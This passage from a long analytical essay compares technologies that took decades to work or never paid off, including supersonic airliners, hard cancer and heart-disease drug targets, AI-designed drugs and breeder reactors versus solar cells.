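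Making the sonic boom quieter restricts the aircraft's size and shape. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a rule proposed by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how the shock waves from different parts of an aircraft merge on their way to the ground into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a boom. A designer can keep the waves apart by making the aircraft long, thin and light, but an airliner needs room for passengers. NASA's X-59, which tests this approach, is about 30 metres long and carries only a pilot, who uses a screen to see ahead because the nose blocks the view.

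Adding fuel is the simplest way to gain range, but it reduces the payload. When payload is 6% of take-off weight, using another 1% of take-off weight for fuel or structure cuts the payload by a sixth. On a 747, where payload was about 20%, the same change cuts it by only a twentieth. An early joke sketch from Douglas Aircraft showed a fuselage full of fuel, with the passengers sitting in the fuel in diving suits.

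### Three programmes

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together, under a treaty with no exit clause. Britain came to regret this, because by 1973 costs had reached about five times the original estimate of £150–170 million. The aircraft first flew in March 1969 and underwent more than 5,000 hours of flight tests, over three times as many as the 747. Its makers built 20, including prototypes, but only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, which got them at a steep discount.

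Both airlines lost money on Concorde in nearly every one of its first five years, even excluding the cost of buying the aircraft. British Airways flew each one for an average of 2.6 hours a day instead of the expected 7.5, so the argument about making more trips was never properly tested. Only the London–New York route was profitable. British Airways later made money by dropping its other scheduled routes, raising fares and cutting overheads. A crash near Paris in 2000 grounded the fleet for more than a year, air travel fell after the attacks of September 2001, and both airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

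The Soviet Tu-144 flew first, in December 1968. Unlike Concorde, it had to burn extra fuel in its exhaust throughout the cruise, which at first limited its range to about 2,600 kilometres. A later version managed about 5,300. The cabin was so loud that passengers passed notes to each other. Aeroflot, the state airline, made only 55 passenger flights with it over seven months, starting in November 1977, and abandoned the aircraft completely in 1983. The Soviet Union didn't have to satisfy shareholders or win over foreign airlines, so the decision to abandon it is good evidence that the cost was the problem.

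President Kennedy announced the American programme in June 1963. Boeing's final design would have flown at nearly Mach 3 with 250 to 300 passengers. In late 1969 the government told Boeing to make it 12 decibels quieter, which by the jet-noise law above means an exhaust about two and a half times as large. This required heavier engines and a heavier wing. The aircraft would then have weighed 45 tonnes more than a 747, cost twice as much and carried two-thirds as many passengers. Boeing told the government that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production. Congress ended the funding in 1971. By then the programme had produced mainly a wooden mock-up, and the government had spent more than $800 million, or about $6 billion in 2024 money.

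NASA and several manufacturers tried again in the 1990s. They aimed for an airliner that would carry 300 people at Mach 2.4 and compete with subsonic aircraft on cost. Materials had improved, but so had subsonic airliners, and the noise limits were getting stricter. The programme ended in 1999 without producing an aircraft.

These attempts were far from independent, because all of them had to overcome wave drag and make enough thrust without too much noise. Wave drag makes supersonic airliners more expensive, but it doesn't make them impossible in the way that the chemistry of lead makes it impossible to produce gold in a furnace.

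### Did the ban on overland flight kill the market?

Supporters of supersonic travel often blame Concorde's failure on regulation instead. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out supersonic service on routes such as New York to Los Angeles. If they are right, Concorde belongs under "held back by choice".

After the government tested repeated sonic booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27% of residents said they could not accept them. The FAA says the ban on civil supersonic flight over land was meant to prevent booms rather than to limit speed, and that researchers at the time couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom.

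Ocean routes provide a test, because airlines could fly supersonically over most of the Atlantic. New York kept Concorde out until 1977, but after that the aircraft could fly between some of the richest cities in the world, almost entirely over water. The other ocean routes lost money, and the London–New York route was profitable only when not counting the cost of developing and buying the aircraft. British Airways still had trouble filling its flights there in 2003.

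By the end of the 1960s, Concorde's British manufacturer could see that most countries would ban supersonic flight over land, but it still expected to sell 200 to 250 aircraft. At one point, airlines held options on more than 100. The bans can't explain why sales fell so far short of a forecast that already allowed for them. Better explanations are the oil crisis, which raised the price of Concorde's fuel, and the 747, which lowered the fares it had to compete with.

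The ban probably did some harm, though. Larger sales would have spread the fixed costs over more aircraft, made spare parts cheaper, and perhaps paid for the improved Concorde the manufacturers had planned. The ban also forced Concorde to slow down over land, where it used a lot of fuel at the lower speed. But cheaper parts would not have closed a fourfold gap in fuel per seat, and an improved model could probably have closed part of it at most. "Works but does not pay" therefore still seems the right code for Concorde, with the ban as a secondary cause.

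### The position in late 2026

The American ban may soon end. The FAA has proposed letting civil aircraft fly faster than sound over the United States if any boom's pressure at the ground stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was nearly twenty times as strong. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026), the FAA promised another proposal before the end of the year. This would cover take-off and landing noise, and the agency wants both rules to be final by mid-2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*.

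Congress is working on the same change. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that the House passed a bill in March and a Senate committee approved its own version in July.

The FAA expects the first operators to meet the limit through a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air near the ground is usually warmer than air at cruising height, so a boom bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft is only slightly supersonic, the boom turns back before it reaches the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025 with a small test aircraft, the XB-1.

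The technique works only up to about Mach 1.15, because in a standard atmosphere without wind, sound travels about 15% faster at the ground than at cruising height. The new rule would allow supersonic flight over land, but it would not halve the journey. Flying from New York to Los Angeles at Mach 1.15 would save a little over an hour compared with Mach 0.85. It would also be hard to do cheaply, because an aircraft's drag coefficient usually peaks around Mach 1 and starts to fall only above about Mach 1.2.

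Flying faster over land would require a quieter sonic boom, which NASA's X-59 is designed to produce. The aircraft first flew faster than sound on 5 June (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026). A week later it reached its target speed and altitude (Cameron, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*, 2026) of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'*, 2026). NASA intends to use it to learn how communities react to a softer boom. Even a soft boom would break the proposed American rule if it exceeded the limit, and the FAA doesn't expect an international standard for such aircraft until 2031. Even if the X-59 succeeds, the same shaping may not work for an aircraft with a passenger cabin.

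Boom Supersonic is developing an airliner called Overture, which would fly at Mach 1.7. Küchemann's rule gives a best lift-to-drag ratio of 11 at that speed, only slightly better than at Mach 2. None of the three largest jet engine manufacturers would build an engine for it, so Boom is designing its own, called Symphony. The engine should be quiet and efficient at low speeds, but perform somewhat worse in supersonic cruise as a result.

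Boom ran the core of this engine for the first time on 21 November, according to *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026). The compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine had never operated together. Boom still has to finish testing the core, develop the complete engine and get it certified. The core will also go into a 42-megawatt gas turbine for AI data centres, and Boom plans to deliver the first of these turbines in mid-2027, well before any airliner.

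Boom has been aiming to launch Overture in 2029. In October, Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, one of Boom's first customers, said this was "not going to happen in ’29", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report that doubts are growing as the company turns to turbines. Selling turbines might help pay for the airliner, and running them for thousands of hours would reveal faults in the core. But a power turbine needs no aviation certificate and its buyers want it now, so Boom could also become a power company and never build an airliner.

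Overture would have some advantages over Concorde, including better computer models, lighter materials and many more air travelers. Its outcome code would change only if it made money for airlines that paid its full price. Airlines can test this on ocean routes without any change in the law, since the proposed rule keeps the existing permission to fly supersonically offshore.

### Other ways to save the time

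No other vehicle has met the goal as stated. Maglev trains cannot cross an ocean, and airliners still fly at about the speed of the first Boeing jets of the 1950s.

Many of Concorde's passengers were crossing the Atlantic for a meeting, and a video call removes the need for that journey at a far lower cost. Video calls are a poor substitute for visiting a relative, seeing a city or inspecting a factory, however. Air travel has kept growing since they became routine, so they have not replaced most trips.

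Passengers also waste less time on subsonic flights than they used to. Suppose a supersonic ticket costs $3,500 extra and saves three and a half hours. For someone who can do nothing useful on board, it is worth buying if their time is worth more than $1,000 an hour. With internet access and a comfortable seat, the same person might get 60% of their normal work done. They then lose only 40% of each hour in the air, so the ticket is worth buying only if their time is worth more than $2,500 an hour. On an overnight flight with a flat bed, a shorter journey may just mean less sleep.

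## Drug targets that resisted decades of work

Drug developers often can't tell whether a project was a good idea until thousands of patients have taken the drug for years, whereas Concorde's designers could calculate why the aircraft burned so much fuel. A drug target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on to treat a disease. Aspirin's target, for example, is an enzyme that helps cause pain and swelling. In this section, the goal is to treat the disease, the technology is a drug that acts on a particular target, and each way of making such a drug is a route.

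Some projects fail because nobody can find a molecule that acts on the target at a safe dose. Drug developers call such targets undruggable. In other projects, the molecule acts on the target as intended, but patients don't benefit because the target was the wrong one. Trying more molecules makes sense for an undruggable target, since only one has to work. It helps much less when the target is wrong, because all the molecules share that problem.

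Suppose each molecule has a 20% chance of acting on the target safely. If the target is 90% likely to be the right one, ten molecules give an 80% chance of a useful drug, and twenty give 89%. If the target is only 30% likely to be right, ten molecules give a 27% chance, and twenty give 30%.

### KRAS and the hidden pocket

KRAS is a protein that works as a switch for cell growth. It is on while it holds a small molecule called GTP, and off once it converts the GTP to GDP. Mutations that keep KRAS on drive many lung and bowel cancers and most pancreatic cancers. Researchers discovered KRAS in the early 1980s, but as *Structural perspectives on recent breakthrough efforts toward direct drugging of RAS* points out, there was no approved drug against it until 2021.

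*Design of new drugs for medullary thyroid carcinoma* gives three reasons for the delay in developing KRAS drugs. KRAS binds GTP tightly, and cells contain plenty of GTP. The protein is shaped like a smooth ball, with no obvious pocket for a drug. Normal cells also need RAS proteins, so a drug that blocks all of them may be toxic.

The grip on GTP ruled out the usual approach, which is to make a molecule that takes GTP's place. To occupy half of the KRAS in a cell, such a drug would need a concentration of

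K × (1 + G / K_GTP)

Here K is the drug concentration that would be enough without GTP, G is the GTP concentration, and K_GTP is the concentration at which GTP fills half of the binding sites. G is about 0.5 thousandths of a mole per litre and K_GTP is roughly 10 trillionths of a mole per litre, so G / K_GTP is about 50 million. Even an excellent drug, with a K of one billionth of a mole per litre, would need about 25 grams per litre of cell fluid. Many successful cancer drugs do compete with ATP, a similar molecule, on enzymes called kinases. But kinases bind ATP much more loosely, so the ratio is nearer 100, and a drug with the same K would need only about 50 millionths of a gram per litre.

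KRAS works only when a fatty tail anchors it to the cell membrane, so in the 1990s companies tried the workaround of blocking farnesyltransferase, the enzyme that adds the tail. Their drugs blocked the enzyme, but a second enzyme can add a similar tail to KRAS. In a trial of 688 patients with pancreatic cancer, median survival was 193 days for those who received one of these drugs, tipifarnib, with chemotherapy and 182 days for those who received chemotherapy without it. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

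The approach that worked targeted a different part of KRAS, so it did not have to compete with GTP. In 2013 Jonathan Ostrem, Kevan Shokat and their colleagues in San Francisco screened 480 small molecules against a mutant form of KRAS called G12C. This mutation replaces the amino acid glycine with cysteine, which reacts readily with certain chemicals. Some of the molecules bonded to the cysteine and settled in a pocket that nobody had seen before, beneath a flexible part of the protein called switch II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that this pocket is essentially absent until a molecule opens it. According to *Targeting small GTPases*, a 1997 screen had already found a molecule that bound there, but only weakly.

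The bond to the cysteine is permanent, which made up for the drug's weak binding. If 1% of the available KRAS bonded to the drug every second, half would be disabled in about 70 seconds, and the cell could replace it only by making more. The drug can attach to mutant G12C because the mutant still switches off from time to time, and the drug attaches while KRAS is off. Normal KRAS has no cysteine in that position, so the drug doesn't bond to it.

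In May 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of these drugs, sotorasib, for lung cancer. In a trial of 345 patients, sotorasib held the cancer back for a median of 5.6 months, compared with 4.5 for chemotherapy, but patients who took it did not live longer. *Targeting KRAS mutations* calls sotorasib and adagrasib, a similar drug, "far from curative". Both drugs work only on the G12C mutation, which occurs in about 13% of American patients with the main type of lung cancer and in only 1 or 2% of those with pancreatic cancer.

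Daraxonrasib, a newer pill, acts on many mutant forms of RAS and on normal RAS. It first binds to cyclophilin A, a common protein inside cells, and together they have enough surface to grip RAS while it is on, even though RAS has no good pocket. OncLive's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* (2026) reports that patients in a randomised trial lived for a median of 13.2 months on daraxonrasib and 6.7 on chemotherapy. *Daraxonrasib extends survival in metastatic pancreatic cancer* (Shroff, 2026) reports that the median time before the cancer progressed also doubled, from 3.6 months to 7.2. The FDA approved the drug in August for patients who have already had treatment or cannot tolerate combination chemotherapy. Rashes and mouth sores are common, so the old worry about harming normal cells had some basis, but patients can tolerate a dose that works.

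*Daraxonrasib's Expanding Reach Signals a New Phase of RAS Inhibition* (Wahner, 2026) describes how developers are now testing RAS drugs earlier in treatment, in other cancers and in combinations. *Precision Targeting of KRAS-Mutant Cancers* also lists drugs for another common mutation, G12D, and molecules that make the cell destroy KRAS. A drug against KRAS therefore "arrived by another route", about forty years after the target was known. This is one of the best cases for the workaround argument, and a count of the routes known in 2010 would have missed the one that worked. But half of the patients on daraxonrasib still died within about 13 months, so the drug has met only part of the medical goal.

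### Why MYC is harder

MYC has been a target for about as long as KRAS and is at least as attractive, since more than half of human cancers have too much of it or fail to control it properly. It turns on genes that cells need to grow. No regulator has approved a drug that acts directly on MYC.

MYC has no small molecule like GTP for a drug to displace, and it has hardly any fixed shape until it pairs with another protein, MAX. The two meet along a long, fairly flat surface that gives a small drug little to bind to. Cancers also usually have too much normal MYC rather than a mutant form, so a drug has no feature like G12C's cysteine to distinguish cancer cells from healthy ones.

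MYC is probably a valid target, though. In 2008 researchers gave mice a gene for Omomyc, a small protein that interferes with MYC. Lung tumours shrank, and side effects in normal tissue were mild and reversible. A version of Omomyc has since had its first trial, in 22 people with advanced cancer. The disease stayed stable in 8 of the 12 whose scans doctors could assess. The trial was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the drug helped.

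Other companies have tried to stop cells from making MYC, but their drugs also affect many other genes. MYC shows that the solution for one undruggable protein may not work for the next. It doesn't show that the workaround argument fails, because it is a censored case, classed as "not yet working".

### Drugs that hit their targets and didn't help

The protein CETP moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so companies expected drugs that block CETP to prevent heart attacks. Four of these drugs reached very large trials, and all four raised HDL cholesterol.

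| Drug | Result | Patients | Rise in HDL cholesterol | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 2006 | 15,067 | 72% | 25% more cardiovascular events and 58% more deaths |
| Dalcetrapib | 2012 | 15,871 | About 30% | No significant difference |
| Evacetrapib | 2015 | 12,092 | About 130% | No significant difference |
| Anacetrapib | 2017 | 30,449 | 104% | 9% fewer major coronary events |

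Torcetrapib raised blood pressure through an effect unrelated to CETP. Other CETP inhibitors didn't share it, so it was reasonable to blame the molecule when torcetrapib failed. Roche, Eli Lilly and Merck each tested an inhibitor without that effect, as the workaround argument recommends. This removed the harm, but it couldn't make raising HDL protective. In 2012 a genetic study found that people born with a variant that raises HDL had no fewer heart attacks than anyone else.

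Even anacetrapib's benefit probably came from lowering LDL and related particles. Over about four years, 10.8% of patients on the drug had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo, so about 100 people would have to take it for four years for one to avoid an event. Merck decided not to apply for approval, which makes anacetrapib a fair example of "works but does not pay". Finding this out took eleven years and more than 73,000 patients.

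CETP inhibitors are now being promoted to doctors on a different theory. Buzby (2025), in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, reports the cardiologist Erin Michos's view that they may help high-risk patients who can't get their LDL low enough. The current candidate, obicetrapib, lowered LDL by about a third compared with placebo in a trial of 2,530 patients published in 2025. PREVAIL, a trial with more than 9,500 patients, is designed to test whether it also prevents heart attacks and strokes. Until a trial shows that it does, obicetrapib is a censored case.

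The enzyme BACE was a less successful drug target. It makes the first cut in producing amyloid, the protein fragments that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Merck's BACE inhibitor verubecestat cut amyloid in spinal fluid by more than 60%, so it blocked the enzyme as intended. But in a trial of 1,958 people with mild to moderate disease, those taking it declined as fast as those on placebo. In another Merck trial, of 1,454 patients at an earlier stage, those on the higher dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

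Four more BACE inhibitors failed in 2018 and 2019. Lilly and AstraZeneca stopped two trials of lanabecestat, which had 3,940 patients in total, because the drug was very unlikely to help. Janssen stopped a 557-person trial of atabecestat after signs of liver damage, and later analysis found that the drug had also worsened thinking and memory. Novartis and Amgen gave up umibecestat because of a similar decline in memory. Eisai and Biogen abandoned elenbecestat, which they had been testing in about 2,200 people.

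BACE had looked like a good target partly because a rare genetic variant found in Iceland reduces its cutting of the amyloid precursor by about 40% and protects carriers against Alzheimer's. But carriers have less amyloid from birth, whereas patients in the trials already had plaques. The drugs also stop BACE from cutting many other proteins that brain cells need, while the variant affects only one. A lower dose given decades earlier might still work, but testing that would take a very long trial in healthy people.

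The enzyme p38, which helps cells make inflammatory signals, posed a different problem. Antibodies against one of these signals, TNF, already worked in rheumatoid arthritis, and researchers hoped a p38 inhibitor could do the same in pill form. In a trial of 204 patients, 18 to 31% of those on pamapimod, depending on the dose, improved by the usual standard, compared with 45% on methotrexate, an old and cheap drug. In another trial, VX-702 reduced signs of inflammation in the blood, but these signs returned within weeks. The likely reason is that other pathways take over when a drug blocks p38. Side effects also limited the doses, so the poor results may be partly due to the particular molecules tested.

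By 2016 companies had dropped 14 p38 projects for rheumatoid arthritis and had none left in development. GSK instead tested its p38 inhibitor, losmapimod, as a treatment after heart attacks. Among 3,503 patients, 8.1% of those on the drug had another serious event within 12 weeks, compared with 7.0% on placebo. In 2024 losmapimod also failed as a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease.

### Meeting the medical goal another way

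Arthritis patients did get a pill, but it blocks a different family of enzymes, the JAK kinases. The FDA approved the first JAK inhibitor for arthritis in 2012. Obesity drugs likewise arrived after decades of failures with other targets.

PCSK9 is the clearest example of a drug target where another technology met the goal. This protein reduces the liver's ability to remove LDL from the blood. In 2003 French researchers found families whose overactive PCSK9 gave them very high cholesterol. Three years later, an American study found that Black participants with a broken copy of the gene had 28% lower LDL and 88% less coronary heart disease. They were otherwise healthy, which suggested that blocking PCSK9 could prevent heart disease safely.

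Drug developers still had to find a way to block PCSK9. The surface that binds the LDL receptor is flat, which makes it hard to target with small molecules but not especially hard with antibodies. Regulators approved two antibodies in 2015. In a trial of 27,564 patients, one of them, evolocumab, lowered LDL by 59%. Over about two years, it cut the share of patients who had a serious cardiovascular event from 11.3% to 9.8%.

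Inclisiran stops the liver from making PCSK9 and needs only two injections a year after the first few months. Results in November showed that it also reduced major cardiovascular events, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026). A pill took longest to arrive. Steinzor (2026), in *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years*, reports that the FDA approved the first one, enlicitide, in July, after it lowered LDL by 55.8% compared with placebo. Three quite different approaches all worked once the target was known to be right.

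Another approach to Alzheimer's disease, using antibodies to remove amyloid after it has formed, has met the goal only in part. Several antibodies failed, but lecanemab showed an effect in a trial of 1,795 people with early disease. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, compared with 1.66 on placebo. That is 27% less decline, but some families may not notice a difference of 0.45 points. About one in eight patients on the drug had brain swelling, usually without symptoms. A second antibody, donanemab, had a similar effect in a trial of 1,736 people. These results make it hard to argue that amyloid is irrelevant, but removing most of it doesn't stop the disease.

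### How often drugs succeed

About one drug in ten that enters human trials is approved, roughly the same share as in the 1960s. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gathered 60 estimates from 25 publications. The average failure rate was 89.7% in the 1960s, fell to 79.5% in the 1980s, and rose to 90.8% in the 2010s. The data end in 2017, and the early figures come from small surveys. Several of the researchers belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that the present system works badly. But other counts give similar figures for recent decades.

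The success rate can stay flat even as drug developers learn, because each new drug has to improve on the ones patients already have, and companies move on to harder targets when they have used up the easier ones. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biological causes, mainly drugs that didn't work well enough or weren't safe.

These rates also leave out most of the difficulty with undruggable targets. A drug enters the count only when it is tested in people, and for thirty years chemists had almost nothing against KRAS worth testing. The one-in-ten figure therefore mostly measures how often projects succeed after finding a plausible molecule, so a forecast for a target without one should start below one in ten.

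Genetic evidence is the best-known way to improve a drug's odds of success. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 target-disease pairs with data on which genes affect which diseases. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first trial to approval as pairs without it. The advantage was greatest in the later trials, which test whether a drug helps patients, as one would expect if genetics helps developers avoid wrong targets. If 10% of projects succeed and 7% have genetic support, a ratio of 2.6 implies success rates of about 23% with support and 9% without.

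About three-quarters of the genetically supported projects would therefore still fail. The ratio may also slightly overstate the benefit of genetic support. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier and warns that such studies look back at projects that mostly didn't start from genetic evidence. Choosing targets by their genetics might work better or worse than the ratio suggests. But *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support, which is consistent with a link between genetic support and success.

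Linking a gene to a disease also doesn't quickly or reliably lead to a drug. Minikel and colleagues cite type 2 diabetes as an example. Of 19 genes in which a single mutation can cause diabetes or a related syndrome, 4 are targets of approved drugs. The 217 genes that surveys of common variants had linked to the disease before 2020 included only one more such target. Where genetic evidence inspired a project, approval came an average of 21 years after the genetic discovery.

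A trial that reported in November shows that good genetic evidence can mislead badly. People who inherit high levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL, have more heart attacks. Pelacarsen lowered those levels by an average of 78% in more than 8,300 patients, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), but cardiovascular outcomes did not improve. Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, calls it the first outcomes trial of a drug aimed at lipoprotein(a). One trial doesn't settle the matter, since inherited differences last a lifetime and the drug acted for only a few years, although the same argument could have been used to defend CETP as a target after 2006.

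### Counting targets instead of drugs

If the workaround argument is right, targets should succeed more often than individual drugs, because a target succeeds if any one of its drugs does. Several counts show that they do, though the size of the difference varies from count to count.

| What is counted | Tried | Succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in clinical trials, 1975–2020 | 5,694 | 956 | 17% |
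| Proteins that those drugs affect | 2,726 | 1,340 | 49% |
| Non-cancer targets with an approved drug or a failure in phase III | 331 | 259 | 78% |
| Pairs of a target type and a disease with a finished project, 1996–2016 | 10,480 | 2,414 | 23% |
| Non-cancer pairs of a target and a disease that reached trials | 37,377 | 4,564 | 12% |

The first two rows come from *The clinical trials puzzle* (Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási, 2023). Its 49% figure is too high for this purpose because it includes proteins that a drug interacts with but doesn't need to in order to work. One approved drug, fostamatinib, accounts for 306 of them, and leaving out all 306 would lower the share to about 43%.

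Rouillard, Hurle and Agarwal (2018), in *Systematic interrogation of diverse Omic data*, found that more than three-quarters of targets succeeded, but they counted only targets with an approved drug or a failure in phase III, the large final trials. This leaves out targets that were abandoned earlier, as most bad ones are. They also scored each target by its best result, and they note that the usual success rate for drugs in phase III is only 58%.

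The last two rows come closer to measuring what a patient or investor would want to know, whether a drug against a particular target will treat a particular disease. The 12% comes from *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* and counts unfinished projects as failures, so the final figure will be higher. The 23% excludes target-disease pairs whose projects were all still open. A reasonable estimate of the success rate is therefore between one in eight and one in four, compared with perhaps two in five if a drug for any disease counts as a success.

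Persistence with a difficult drug target sometimes succeeds. Between 1996 and 2016, companies finished 49 projects against NS5B, which was a good target because the hepatitis C virus needs this enzyme to copy itself. Only two projects succeeded, but one produced sofosbuvir, and combinations that include it now cure most patients. The other 47 failed mostly because of toxic molecules and resistance. Over the same period, companies dropped 28 projects that used ACAT inhibitors against clogged arteries, and none succeeded. Nobody could have told in advance from the number of failures alone which of the two targets deserved more money.

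### Have AI-designed drugs changed the odds?

AI has not yet changed the rate that matters most, the share of drug candidates that win approval. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that by October the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had found or designed. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, and the agency should decide on it early in 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is debatable, since Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

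Approval of zasocitinib would also provide little evidence about wrong targets, because the drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme already targeted by a psoriasis drug that the FDA approved in 2022. It would be good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a target already known to be right.

The early results fit this division. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase I, which mainly tests safety and dose, but that the advantage may not last. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed phase I, but only 4 of 10 had passed phase II, where a drug first has to show signs of helping patients. That is close to the usual rate, though ten drugs are far too few to detect a moderate improvement. If AI raised the phase I success rate from 60% to 85% and changed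 nothing else, the overall success rate would rise from 10% to about 14%.

AI can also help to choose targets, which would matter more. Verge Genomics used it to find a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but Bilodeau notes that the drug did not get past an early trial. Insilico Medicine has had better results with rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped to find both the target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. That is promising, but it took a trial more than 400 times as large to establish the effect of anacetrapib.

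The drugs in these trials also came from AI models that are now several years old. Clinical trials take about six years, so even if today's models choose targets much better, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects of AI in biology generally, approval rates would hardly reflect the improvement before the 2030s.

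## Why some barriers were got round and others were not

Drug developers eventually found a pocket in KRAS, but nobody found a cheap way to fly an airliner faster than sound. A protein and an airliner differ in so many ways that almost anything could explain the contrast. Comparing more cases, including some that closely resemble each other, narrows the possible explanations. People pursued each of the twelve technologies below for at least two decades. The first six never became practical, and the last six did so only late. The spending figures are rough.

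| Technology | Years of pursuit | Spending | Main barrier | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast breeder reactors | 1940s to now | Up to $100 billion | Costly, unreliable plants and cheap uranium | Works but does not pay |
| Cellulosic ethanol | 1970s to now | Several billion dollars | Breaking down tough plant fibre cheaply | Works but does not pay |
| Maglev trains | 1960s to now | Tens of billions | Each line needs its own expensive track | Works but does not pay |
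| Hydrogen cars | 1960s to now | Over $10 billion | Wasted energy and few filling stations | Goal met by another technology |
| Superconducting computers | 1950s to now | Hundreds of millions | Extreme cold and poor memory chips | Goal met by another technology |
| X-ray lithography | 1972 to about 2000 | About $1 billion | Fragile, full-size masks | Goal met by another technology |
| Solar cells | 1954 to 2010s | Hundreds of billions, mostly subsidies | Cost | Arrived as planned |
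| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986 to 2019 | About $10 billion | Too little light | Arrived as planned |
| mRNA vaccines | 1990 to 2020 | Several billion before 2020 | The body attacks and destroys RNA | Arrived as planned |
| Driverless taxis | 1950s to 2020s | About $100 billion | Rare and confusing situations on the road | Arrived by another route |
| Obesity drugs | 1930s to 2021 | Billions | Weak effects or serious harm | Arrived by another route |
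| Video calling | 1950s to 2000s | $500 million by AT&T alone | Network capacity | Arrived by another route |

Some of these codes are debatable. Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities, but it hasn't shown that fares cover its costs. "Superconducting computers" here means fast ordinary computers, not quantum computers built from similar circuits. Most of the cases are famous, so we can't use the table to estimate a base rate.

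### Breeder reactors and solar cells

In 1951 a small breeder reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs. Three years later Bell Labs demonstrated a silicon solar cell that turned 6% of sunlight into electricity. Breeders looked more promising for decades, and in the 1970s their advocates expected thousands of them within about forty years.

*Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) explains that breeder reactors were attractive because they could get up to a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of uranium. Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. A breeder uses spare neutrons to turn the rest, uranium-238, into plutonium, and it makes more plutonium than it burns.

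Breeding works best with fast neutrons, and water slows neutrons down, so designers cooled the reactor with liquid sodium. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and in the boiler only a thin metal wall separates the sodium from the water it heats. The sodium around the core also becomes radioactive, so designers added a second sodium loop between the core and the boiler, which raised the cost. To repair anything inside the reactor, operators may have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and flush out what is left, which can take months or years.

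France's Superphénix, the only breeder of full commercial size, produced less than 7% of the electricity it could have generated over its life, compared with an average of about 80% for ordinary reactors. Russia's smaller BN-600 did much better, despite 27 sodium leaks and 14 fires between 1980 and 1997. Its designers had put the steam generators in separate bunkers and included a spare, and its operators were willing to keep running it. Sodium is therefore manageable, but it requires extra equipment and a tolerance for leaks and fires.

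The main obstacle to breeder reactors is their price. Cochran and colleagues estimate that a breeder would cost at least $1,000 more per kilowatt to build than an ordinary reactor. If investors need 10% of that back each year and the plant runs 90% of the time, the difference adds 1.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. Uranium at $130 a kilogram adds only 0.3 cents in an ordinary reactor. If other fuel costs were equal, uranium would have to exceed $560 a kilogram before a breeder made up for its extra construction cost. Instead, prospectors found more uranium, and nuclear power grew to only about a tenth of the capacity forecasters projected in the early 1970s.

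The report comes from an arms-control group, which has its own reasons to oppose the use of plutonium. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the report's chapter on Russia, did not share its pessimism about the future of breeders. But the reactors' poor operating record is hard to dispute. The group's shorter article, *It's time to give up on breeder reactors* (2010), estimates their cost at $100 billion over more than sixty years. That is probably too high, since the $50 billion that Western governments reported spending on research also covers other fission reactors.

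Russia has since brought the larger BN-800 into service, while Japan has given up on its Monju reactor. *India's nuclear journey* (Basu, 2026) reports that India began building a 500-megawatt prototype in 2004 and once expected to finish it in 2010. *While the World Watched Iran, India Quietly Made a Nuclear Breakthrough* (Pereira, 2026) celebrated progress there in April. Years of steady, cheap operation would change the outcome code, but a successful start alone would not.

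Solar cells had an equally unpromising start, since they cost far too much to supply a house. But from 1958 they were needed on satellites, whose owners would pay very high prices for a lightweight power source. Remote telephone relays, navigation buoys and pocket calculators followed. Sales to each group of customers gave manufacturers the experience to make cells cheap enough for the next. In today's money, a solar module cost about $100 a watt in the mid-1970s, and it now costs less than 20 cents a watt in much of the world.

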